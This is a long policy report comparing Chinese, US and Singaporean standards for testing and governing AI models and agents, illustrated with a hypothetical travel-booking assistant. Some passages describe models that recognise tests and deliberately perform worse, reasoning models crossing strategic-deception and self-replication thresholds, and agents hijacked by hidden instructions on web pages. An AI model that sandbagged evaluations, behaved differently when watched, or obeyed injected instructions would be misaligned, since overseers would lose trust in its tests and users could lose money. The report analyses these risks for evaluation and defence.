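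The guide also covers preparations before design starts. The company plans how a person could take over with a single action, restore an earlier version or shut the system down in an emergency. It names one person with primary responsibility for security, and arranges to keep records of important decisions, such as which model and data sources to use. If the scenario, the level of intelligence or the number of users later changes significantly, the company repeats its security tests. If the safeguards no longer work, it goes back to the planning stage.

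China has a separate four-level scale in YD/T 7173-2026, a recommended standard for the communications industry that takes effect on 1 November 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. 宋 (2026) reports in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* that organisations grade each risk as low, medium, high or severe. A small financial loss or limited damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk, while a halt to its key business or a leak of its key data is a severe one. An unacceptable risk also counts as a "hidden danger", which is graded on a further three-level scale.

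There is no obvious way to convert these four levels into TC260's five, so a company may have to grade the same product twice. It may also get different results from the two scales, because the examples 宋 reports all concern damage to organisations, whereas TC260's domains include effects on how people think.

*《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes the five levels in a June 2026 Chinese industry guide to assistant agents. The levels show how well an agent can withstand attacks, not how much risk it poses. A higher level is therefore better in that guide, whereas in TC260's draft it means greater risk.

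### Limits for the most severe risks

Ranking risks works well enough when a company can correct its mistakes afterwards, but is less suitable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For a risk like that, a developer needs to decide in advance what would make it stop.

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-1, first published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025, covers managing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general models with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Under this guidance, a developer considers who might misuse a planned model and how, estimates what the model will be able to do, and decides what level of misuse risk is unacceptable. The developer should then release the model only if it can keep the risk below that level. NIST again lets the developer set the level, even for misuse involving chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks.

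The second draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This gives developers a useful baseline, but the baseline shifts as new models are released. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases could add up to a large one that no developer had to justify.

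#### Red lines and yellow lines

The nonprofit Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each severe risk: a red line marks an unacceptable level, and a yellow line gives an early warning before a model reaches it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already described the idea, with only basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous checks and safety procedures for those above it.

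*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that when a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protective measures and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's further development or public release. The yellow line is arguably more useful, because a developer with only a red line might learn of the problem after it had finished training the model, when a thief could already steal the weights.

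The red lines are fairly loose. One for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A good textbook lowers those barriers a little, so the developer has to decide how much is too much. The framework pairs this line with benchmark tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills, but somebody still has to choose the score that crosses it. NIST's idea of marginal risk could help with that choice.

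The framework has at least been put to use. →

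## Testing a model before release

Once the travel company has set its limits, it can test whether the assistant stays within them. NIST's guidance covers what to measure and how to make the results credible. China's main standard for generative AI services also specifies sample sizes, question quotas and pass rates. Neither country's text gives much guidance on testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, so government institutes and a few laboratories run separate tests for those risks.

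### What NIST would have a developer measure

Measure is the longest of the four functions in the AI RMF, with 22 of the 72 subcategories. It starts with choosing methods and metrics for the most significant risks from the Map stage. The organisation should also write down which risks it cannot or will not measure. This is one of the more useful entries, because readers tend to assume a test report covers everything important. For example, the travel company may have no good way to measure whether customers come to trust the assistant too much, and it should say so in its report.

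Thirteen of the subcategories concern the evaluation itself. The team documents its test sets, metrics and tools, and checks the system against the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Test conditions should be similar to real use, because an assistant that handles tidy questions from its own engineers well may do much worse when a user types "flihgts ny nxt fri 2 kids". Measure comes closest to setting a pass mark on safety, where the team should show that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely.

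NIST calls these checks test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification establishes whether the team built the system to its specification, and validation establishes whether the system suits its purpose. For example, if the specification is "book the cheapest flight", an assistant that always does so passes verification, but it fails validation if the cheapest flight has a 19-hour stopover that customers hate. NIST wants TEVV to continue throughout a system's life, not just before launch.

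The AI RMF also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A company can therefore follow NIST's recommendation by using an in-house expert from another team. That person will know the product well, but works for the same employer and may be under the same pressure to meet a launch date.

NIST has tested other people's systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification, and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. Most of these evaluations measured accuracy and robustness. Bias, interpretability and transparency are harder to measure, and NIST still describes its work on them as under investigation.

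A company that wants to design its own assessment can use the draft TEVV-Athlon Framework. The company starts from its own objectives and puts a system through a set of events, as in a decathlon, each of which produces data on something it wants to measure. For the travel assistant, one event might be a set of factual questions about visas and another a week of simulated bookings. ANSI reports that the method is meant to suit everything from simple statistical models to agents. Public comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

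### Guidance on benchmarks

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI, usually a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Software can run one overnight at little cost, so benchmarks are often the first test a small company tries. They are also easy to misuse. Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and report different scores because one gave the model a calculator or let it try each question five times.

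NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 deals with this kind of test. It came out on 30 January 2026, and the comment period ran until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, and covers the work in three stages:

1. define the objective of the evaluation and select benchmarks
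2. implement and run the evaluation
3. analyse and report the results

A team should decide what it needs to measure before it chooses a benchmark. If it starts with a popular benchmark, it will usually find a reason why the score is relevant. A travel company, for example, may need to know how often its assistant gives wrong visa advice, which a test of graduate-level physics doesn't measure. Once the team has found or written suitable questions, it should settle the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts before the run. It should report these settings with the score so that another team could repeat the test.

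NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and plans guidance on other types of evaluation. A single benchmark score can hide how unreliable an agent is. For example, an assistant that makes nine out of ten bookings correctly may score well, but one customer in ten would get a wrong booking. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University pointed NIST to their work on the reliability of agents.

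Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) has similar gaps. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, test agents or carry out "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. For agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, among other sources. A small company would therefore have to put together its test plan from several documents.

### NIST's evaluation platform

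In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform on which it runs the tests itself. Outside data providers submit datasets that nobody else can access, each with a meaningful task to perform on it. Outside model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data and scores with the same metrics. Developers cannot train their models on the hidden data, so good scores are harder to fake.

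In its road map of 24 July, NIST (2026) reported that AITE had only three tasks and results from a single model. The tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. None of them measures a risk from the Generative AI Profile. NIST also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. It plans to expand AITE to hundreds of tasks in four phases, without fixed dates, and to publish a leaderboard with scores and their uncertainty.

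The travel company could still benefit by providing data. If NIST accepted a set of its past bookings, the company would learn how several leading models handle them without running the comparison itself. Participation is voluntary, and there is no pass mark.

### The Chinese test procedure

GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard for generative AI services, is much more specific. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 released in February 2024 to support the safety assessments companies submit when they register a service. Companies could do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. The 2025 standard keeps almost all of the earlier numbers but moves many of them.

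| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 | Place in the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy content in a data source | At most 5% | At most 5% | Main text |
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items, at least 96% clean | 4,000 items for each type of data, at least 96% clean | Appendix B |
| Automated check of training data | 10% of the data, at least 98% clean | 10% of each type of data, at least 98% clean | Appendix B |
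| Size of the main question bank | 2,000 | 2,000 | Appendix B |
| Clean answers | At least 90% in each of three samples of 1,000 | At least 90% in each of two samples of 1,000 | Pass rate in main text, samples in Appendix B |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | At least 95% of 300 | At least 95% of 300 | Appendix B |
| Refusal of permitted questions | At most 5% of 300 | At most 5% of 300 | Appendix B |

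The last column matters because only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are requirements. The contents page of the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks both appendices as informative (not binding), and Appendix B offers reference methods for an assessment. In the 2024 text, the pass rates for training data and refusals were also requirements, while the size of the question bank was a recommendation. An official who reviews a service may well expect the full procedure anyway, since there is no alternative set of numbers.

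#### Training data

Before collecting data from a website or buying a dataset, the provider takes a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content falls under the 29 "illegal and unhealthy" risks. After collection, it samples again and drops any source that exceeds the same limit. It then filters the remaining data using keywords, classification models (software trained to sort content into categories) and manual spot checks.

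An assessor then tests the filtered data. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text, images, audio or video, and at least 96% have to be clean. Software checks at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% of those items have to pass. The drafters probably set a higher limit for software because they assumed it would miss some bad content that a person would notice, so more of the same data would pass.

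The tests for permission to use the data allow no failures. The assessor checks the licences of at least 10% of the open-source datasets and the collection records of at least 1,000 items the provider gathered itself. The assessor also checks a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set for personal information. If an item contains any, the provider needs the person's consent or another legal basis.

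That is very demanding for a model trained on web pages. If one item in 1,000 contains personal information that the provider had no right to use, the chance that a sample of 4,000 includes none is about 1.8% (0.999 to the power of 4,000). Chinese law has exceptions, including one for some information that is already public, and a provider would have to rely heavily on them. In a note to its translation of the standard, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

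#### The question bank

To test the model's answers, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank has to cover every language the service supports and every type of output. Each of the 17 risks concerning political and social content or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

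The assessor draws two random samples of at least 1,000 questions each. People judge the answers to one sample, and the assessor uses keywords and classification models to check the answers to the other. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass.

Allowing a 10% failure rate in a public service is less lenient than it sounds, because the test questions target the risks and are far more provocative than what most people type into a chatbot. The test also applies to the model's output before any filter has blocked or altered it. The service needs separate checks on what users type.

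The more serious weakness is that the pass rate averages all the risks together. With the smallest question bank and the lowest quota, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten questions on privacy. The model could fail all of them and lose only one percentage point. A minimum pass rate for each risk would fix this, but it would need larger quotas, because ten questions are too few for a reliable score.

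#### Refusals in both directions

A model could pass the 90% test by refusing to answer anything sensitive. The provider therefore needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, customs, geography and history, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

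Testing in both directions is the best idea in the procedure. If a company counted only bad answers, its model would gradually come to refuse too much to be useful, including ordinary questions about Chinese history. The permitted bank discourages this by testing questions the model should answer. The rule for specialised models is odd, though. If the travel assistant doesn't deal with health, the company can leave health questions out of the permitted bank, but must then add them to the questions the assistant should refuse. The company would therefore have to decide whether a question about travel vaccinations is about health or travel before putting it in either bank.

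The provider still writes its own test questions, so it could meet every quota with easy ones. The procedure has no set of secret questions like NIST's to catch this. Regulators and outside assessors can use the same methods with their own questions, which would be a much better test.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), a recommended Chinese standard, provides metrics for how well large models understand and generate content. GB/T 45654 does not measure how capable a model is.

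### What a pass proves

A score on 1,000 questions is only an estimate, so a model that falls short of the Chinese standard can pass by luck. Suppose a model would give a clean answer to 88% of all the questions a provider could reasonably ask, which is below the standard. On 1,000 random questions it would average 880 clean answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. It needs 900 to pass. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that is about 2.7%.

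The chance rises steeply as the model gets closer to the limit:

| True rate of clean answers | Chance of at least 900 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 86% | Less than 0.1% |
| 88% | About 2.7% |
| 89% | About 17% |
| 90% | About 53% |
| 92% | About 99% |

The test is good at catching a model that is clearly too weak, but the result for a model near the limit depends largely on chance. A model that exactly meets the requirement has a 47% chance of failing. The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions, two points below the required 95%, still passes about one time in ten.

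The problem is worse because the procedure sets no limit on repeated attempts. If a company with the 88% model drew a new sample after each failure and changed nothing else, it would have about a 24% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Requiring a pass on both a manual and an automated sample makes this harder, though a model that passes one by luck may also pass the other by luck, since both samples come from the same bank. Reporting every attempt would be a simple remedy.

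These calculations assume that the questions are independent draws from a large pool. But real question banks contain groups of similar questions, and some questions are much harder than others. In AI 800-3, NIST addresses this with generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation in a score. NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This helps buyers judge how a model would do on similar questions that are not in the benchmark.

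#### When there are no failures

Even a model with a perfect score may sometimes fail. Suppose the travel company shows its assistant 1,000 hotel pages with hidden instructions to pay a stranger, and the assistant never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the company can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, but not a lower one. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate this upper limit as 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* trials.

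At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures daily. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but this test can't distinguish between those cases. The company would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in a million.

How closely the trials resemble ordinary use also matters. Most hotel pages contain no hidden instructions. If one in 1,000 has them, a million uses a day would include 1,000 attacks, and a 0.3% failure rate would mean three stolen payments. But criminals who notice which attacks work will soon raise that proportion.

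### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do if somebody wanted to cause harm, regardless of how it behaves with ordinary users. TC260-003 called on providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or threshold. The 2025 standard has no such passage.

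#### The US centre and its partners

In the United States, the main civilian tester is a small centre within NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its tests. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Much of CAISI's published work compares Chinese models with American ones. In November 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1 and behind the leading American models.

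The test of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, was narrower and more informative about risk. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model became available and a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They used two cyber tests:

- **ExploitBench**, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to progress from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target.
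- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on a target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

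The averages understate how dangerous Kimi K3 is, because it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and a criminal could also try repeatedly. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was built with a route for the attacker.

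The samples are also small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and no successes on 41 flaws is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The two institutes called their assessment preliminary, and it supports the broad ranking of the models better than it supports any exact difference between them.

CAISI has also worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Its 600 questions cover processes with both good and bad uses, such as synthesising a particular kind of substance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

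DualChem also measures whether models hold back when they should. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. This usefully complements the Chinese refusal test, whose two banks contain questions that a model should clearly refuse or clearly answer, because most of the hard decisions in chemistry are about questions in between.

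#### Classified tests

In June 2026, a US executive order set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first trusted partners receive it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework for these tests in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

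There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability is partly a guide to hacking. There is less reason to hide who judges the results and by what rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. It proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers.

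CAISI has published less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. Later that month the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift, but guidance on how to test does not replace test results. Companies that buy AI models could at least use the Kimi K3 report to decide how much to worry about a particular model.

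#### The Shanghai reports

The best-known Chinese counterpart is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report published by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in July 2025. The laboratory assessed a range of Chinese and foreign models against the yellow and red lines of its own framework in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

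No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's views. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biology and chemistry, and wanted more detailed study before making a stronger claim.

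That last finding is the most useful for a developer. A benchmark can show that a model knows as much as a trained biologist about laboratory procedures, but not whether a beginner could carry them out with the model's help. The laboratory was right to report this uncertainty instead of declaring a pass. The results are old for this field, and the cyber results in particular would be a poor guide to models like Kimi K3. A later edition, in early 2026, covered five of the areas again, with harder cyberattack scenarios.

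The Shanghai reports cover more kinds of risk, including deception and self-replication, than the published American tests. The American and British test of Kimi K3 is easier to interpret, because an attack on a network either reaches the last step or doesn't. Neither China nor the United States requires such tests for passing its general AI standard.

### How tests mislead

#### Leaked questions

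Benchmark questions end up on the internet, where developers get training data. A model trained on a question may have memorized the answer, in which case its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. This can happen without the developer cheating, because copies of a popular benchmark turn up in forums, papers and other datasets, where a filter can easily miss them.

Testers usually keep their questions secret so that models cannot have read the answers beforehand. AITE keeps its data sealed off, and Scale withheld the DualChem questions from developers. OpenAI went further in one biology test for its GPT-6.2 models. According to the company's account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), it collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, then had the model predict whether each experiment would support a hypothesis. No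 model could have read the answers. But 21 results are very few, and the test is hard to repeat because the academics will presumably publish them.

Monthly updates, as in the Chinese standard, also help, as long as the provider writes new questions rather than rewording old ones. With any secret test, though, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. A good compromise is to publish the method, the number of questions and a few retired examples, while keeping the current questions private.

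#### Weak attempts to draw out abilities

A model can also appear safer than it is because the testers did not try hard enough to get its best performance. Evaluators call this effort "elicitation". A model may fail a hacking task with a plain prompt but succeed when it has a command line, a notebook for its plans and several hours to work. Attackers will look for the set-up that works, so testers who use a poor one underestimate the risk.

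Developers have an incentive to test less thoroughly, since a lower score on a dangerous-capability test means fewer restrictions. Outside testers can face practical limits. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. They also capped each attempt in the simulated network at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The model might have completed the attack more often with a higher cap.

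UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards because a refusal shows little about what a model can do. UK AISI also combines long simulated attacks with tasks that isolate specific cyber skills at four levels of difficulty. This lets it see whether a model fails a long attack because it lacks a skill or because it loses track of the plan. For an open-weight model, testers should also try additional training, as an attacker could. They should report the budget, tools and number of attempts so that readers know how hard the testers tried.

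Testers can also measure how well people perform with the model, instead of testing the model alone. In a typical uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others with only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, the subject of NIST's November 2026 draft. Such studies take weeks and need many volunteers. Because it would be unethical to have volunteers make a real weapon, testers use harmless substitutes, and then have to argue that success with the substitute would carry over to the real task.

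#### Models that recognise a test

A larger sample or a better set-up does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Framework 3.0 describes models that deliberately performed worse for this reason. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well when the test measures refusals, or do unusually badly when it measures dangerous capabilities, and either result looks reassuring. The statistics above do not guard against this, because they all depend on the model treating a test question like any other.

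Chinese refusal tests may be especially easy for a model to recognise, since few real users ask about subversion, separatism and obscenity in quick succession. Simulated networks also contain clues, such as machines with no employees or email. Testers can remove some of these clues by mixing test questions into realistic conversations or copying a real company's systems more closely. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results.

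Testers who can read a model's written reasoning can search it for remarks about being tested. Researchers are also trying to detect signs in the model's internal activity that it recognizes a test. Neither method is dependable yet, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, and a signal in its internal activity can be interpreted in more than one way. Outside assessors often can't see either the reasoning or the internal activity, which is an argument for giving them more than the public version of a model.

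An easier option for the travel company is to run the assistant on copies of real customer requests before launch, with the payment system disconnected and a person checking what it would have bought. Because the requests come from real customers, they look like ordinary use. The assistant might still detect that no payment goes through, so the company should have the disconnected system return normal-looking receipts.

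## Extra requirements for AI agents

Once the travel company reconnects the payment system after its tests, the assistant can spend a customer's money before anyone has read its output. Standards for chatbots do little to address this risk. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that China's earlier rules on generative AI focused mainly on content, algorithms and data protection. Security researchers studying open-source agents have since found stolen credentials, leaks of company data, and hidden instructions that led agents to take unauthorised actions. A filter that checks the assistant's replies for illegal content would probably miss all of these problems.

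Much of an agent's risk comes from what its developer adds to the language model: tools, accounts, a memory, and instructions on when to act without asking. A travel assistant that can only read hotel prices can mislead a customer. If the same assistant can also charge a stored card, it can lose the customer's money, even though the underlying model hasn't changed. Developers therefore can't detect this added risk by testing the model alone.

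Wen Yuheng, the law professor who commented on Framework 3.0, said in a China Central Television interview that large models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks at the end of 2025 (reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Over the following year, governments and companies published several texts on agents, which differ considerably in status.

### State guidance and industry documents

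#### China

Agents come first among the application risks in Framework 3.0, and Appendix 2 is an "agentic AI risk management framework". The main text and official commentary describe the general approach. One of TC260's five principles, on preventing loss of control, identifies runaway agent behaviour as a prominent risk and calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. Under the framework, companies should also build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal.

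Li Yangchun, whose institute helped write the framework, told China Central Television that tests should change with the technology and the setting. He described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review some cases and make spot checks. Wen said in a television interview excerpted by China Daily that regulators may use the non-binding framework as a benchmark.

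China is preparing more formal standards, including the mandatory one on basic security for agents. In June 2026 it issued its first national standard for connecting agents to each other, which includes a unified identity system and is meant to cut costs and improve security (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). A major standards body has also published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to aisafetychina, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Earlier official warnings were mostly responses to particular products, such as the autonomous agent OpenClaw.

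The five-level guide of June 2026 is an industry document. Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, published it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations. Both lead publishers have close ties to the state, but the guide is not a national standard. 曹 and 向 describe the levels as follows:

- **L1**: basic protection that meets the industry's minimum requirements.
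- **L2**: stronger controls and auditing, enough to resist ordinary attacks.
- **L3**: protection throughout the agent's life, against more advanced attacks.
- **L4**: security for several agents or devices that work together, including across organisations.
- **L5**: layered defences and a traceable audit record, against skilled attackers who persist for a long time.

The scale combines cooperation between agents (L4) with the strength of the attacker (L5), and the two don't always go together. A travel assistant that works alone but has access to thousands of cards might need L5's defences and have little use for L4's. The drafters also recommend building agents on a vetted body of knowledge, such as Xinhua's own news and policy texts, which would benefit Xinhuanet if companies took the advice.

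#### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, issued its voluntary guidance in January 2026. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a vendor's summary, lists version 1.5 from that June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks Unique to Agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy as central. The action-space is the set of tools and systems the agent may use, and its autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people oversee it.

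An organisation can adjust an agent's autonomy and action-space separately. The travel company could let the assistant search freely but not pay, which gives it a lot of autonomy in a small action-space. Or it could let the assistant use every tool but require approval at each step.

Before deploying an agent, the organisation decides whether the task suits one. Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI* lists the factors: the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, its autonomy, and the complexity of the task. Reversibility is the most useful addition to the Chinese grading factors of scenario, intelligence and scale. For example, mistakenly booking a hotel room with free cancellation does much less harm than mistakenly booking a non-refundable flight at the same price.

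The later edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* has a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. These risks would matter to the travel company if hotels began using their own agents, because the assistant would then negotiate with another company's software.

#### The United States

NIST's AI RMF applies to agents, like other AI systems, but has no separate requirements for them. NIST has addressed agents through several smaller projects. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", selections from its catalogue of security controls, for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked the public how to secure agents. The following month NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity. A concept paper from its cybersecurity centre discussed how organisations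 could identify agents and control what they may do.

These documents started the work but set no requirements, so they gave the travel company less to act on than Singapore's framework did. An earlier NIST experiment is more immediately useful. In January 2025, testers tried to hijack an agent in simulated settings that included travel booking and banking. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, but a company that tests its agent only against well-known attacks could still badly underestimate the danger.

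| Text | Publisher | Kind | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0, including Appendix 2 | TC260, under CAC guidance | State guidance | Non-binding, September 2026 |
| Agent interconnection standard | Chinese standards authorities | National standard | Issued June 2026 |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore | State guidance | Voluntary, version 1.5 of June 2026 |
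| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | State programme | Launched February 2026 |
| Five-level guide for assistant agents | Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Industry document | Voluntary, June 2026 |

### The four groups of agent risk

TC260 groups the risks of agents by identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. The June guide offers safeguards for each group, covering an agent's work from the user's input to cooperation with other agents. Its assessment methods include reviewing documents, checking the system's configuration, trying to break into the system, and testing business processes. A company therefore needs records that an assessor can compare with the running system.

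#### Identity and permissions

If a company manages an agent's identity badly, someone may steal its credentials or impersonate it. The agent may also have more authority than its job requires. In either case, the agent or an impostor could use tools, carry out sensitive operations or open data without proper approval. The travel assistant, for example, needs to charge a customer's card but not to read two years of card statements.

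The usual safeguard is to give an agent only the permissions it needs. The June guide applies this to the agent's tools, while Singapore's framework has organisations restrict both tools and data at the design stage. Inside Privacy adds that each agent should have a traceable identity linked to a person responsible for it. This helps when something goes wrong, because several agents may share one company account, whose records would not show which of them acted.

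A register of agents would be good evidence. It could list each agent's owner, its permissions, the reason for each permission and the date of the last review. An assessor could then compare the register with the agents' actual settings. Temporary permissions are worth checking because an engineer may grant one to fix a problem and forget to remove it.

#### Planning

An agent can misunderstand what a user wants, drift away from the task, or pursue a goal that an attacker has planted. TC260 attributes these failures to limits in the agent's design, changes in its surroundings, and outside interference. Suppose a customer asks an agent for the cheapest way to reach a wedding in Lisbon on Saturday, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for a flight that lands that evening, after the ceremony. The purchase fails the customer even though no attacker interfered and the payment went through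 correctly.

The June guide requires defences against hidden instructions at the input stage and human review of high-risk operations at the execution stage. Human review is the better protection in the wedding case, because a filter for hostile text would not flag the request. But the reviewer needs to see the arrival time as well as the price.

The company can log the request, the plan, each action and who approved it. It should not rely on the model's written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Even a complete log only records what the assistant did, so staff would have to compare a sample of bookings with the original requests to find out whether the plans suited the customers, which is slow but hard to replace.

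#### Tool use

An agent depends on tools, plug-ins and connections to other services. An attacker may take over one of these, tamper with it or contaminate the data it returns, and heavy use can overload it. For example, the travel assistant might receive a message through its hotel database with false bank details for a hotel. Even if it followed its instructions exactly, it would send the money to the wrong account.

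Under the June guide, the agent's tool calls go through a gateway, where the company can block anything the agent has no permission to do. The agent also acts in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from a mistake. The company could show an assessor its list of approved tools, with their versions, and the gateway's log of allowed and blocked calls. A log with no blocked calls in six months would deserve a closer look, since the gateway may be letting everything through.

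Outside checks of these components are still weak in China. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC technical centre that helped write Framework 3.0, told China Central Television that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of how well safety guardrails work. A company trying to follow the framework carefully may therefore have trouble finding someone to verify its tools.

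#### Memory

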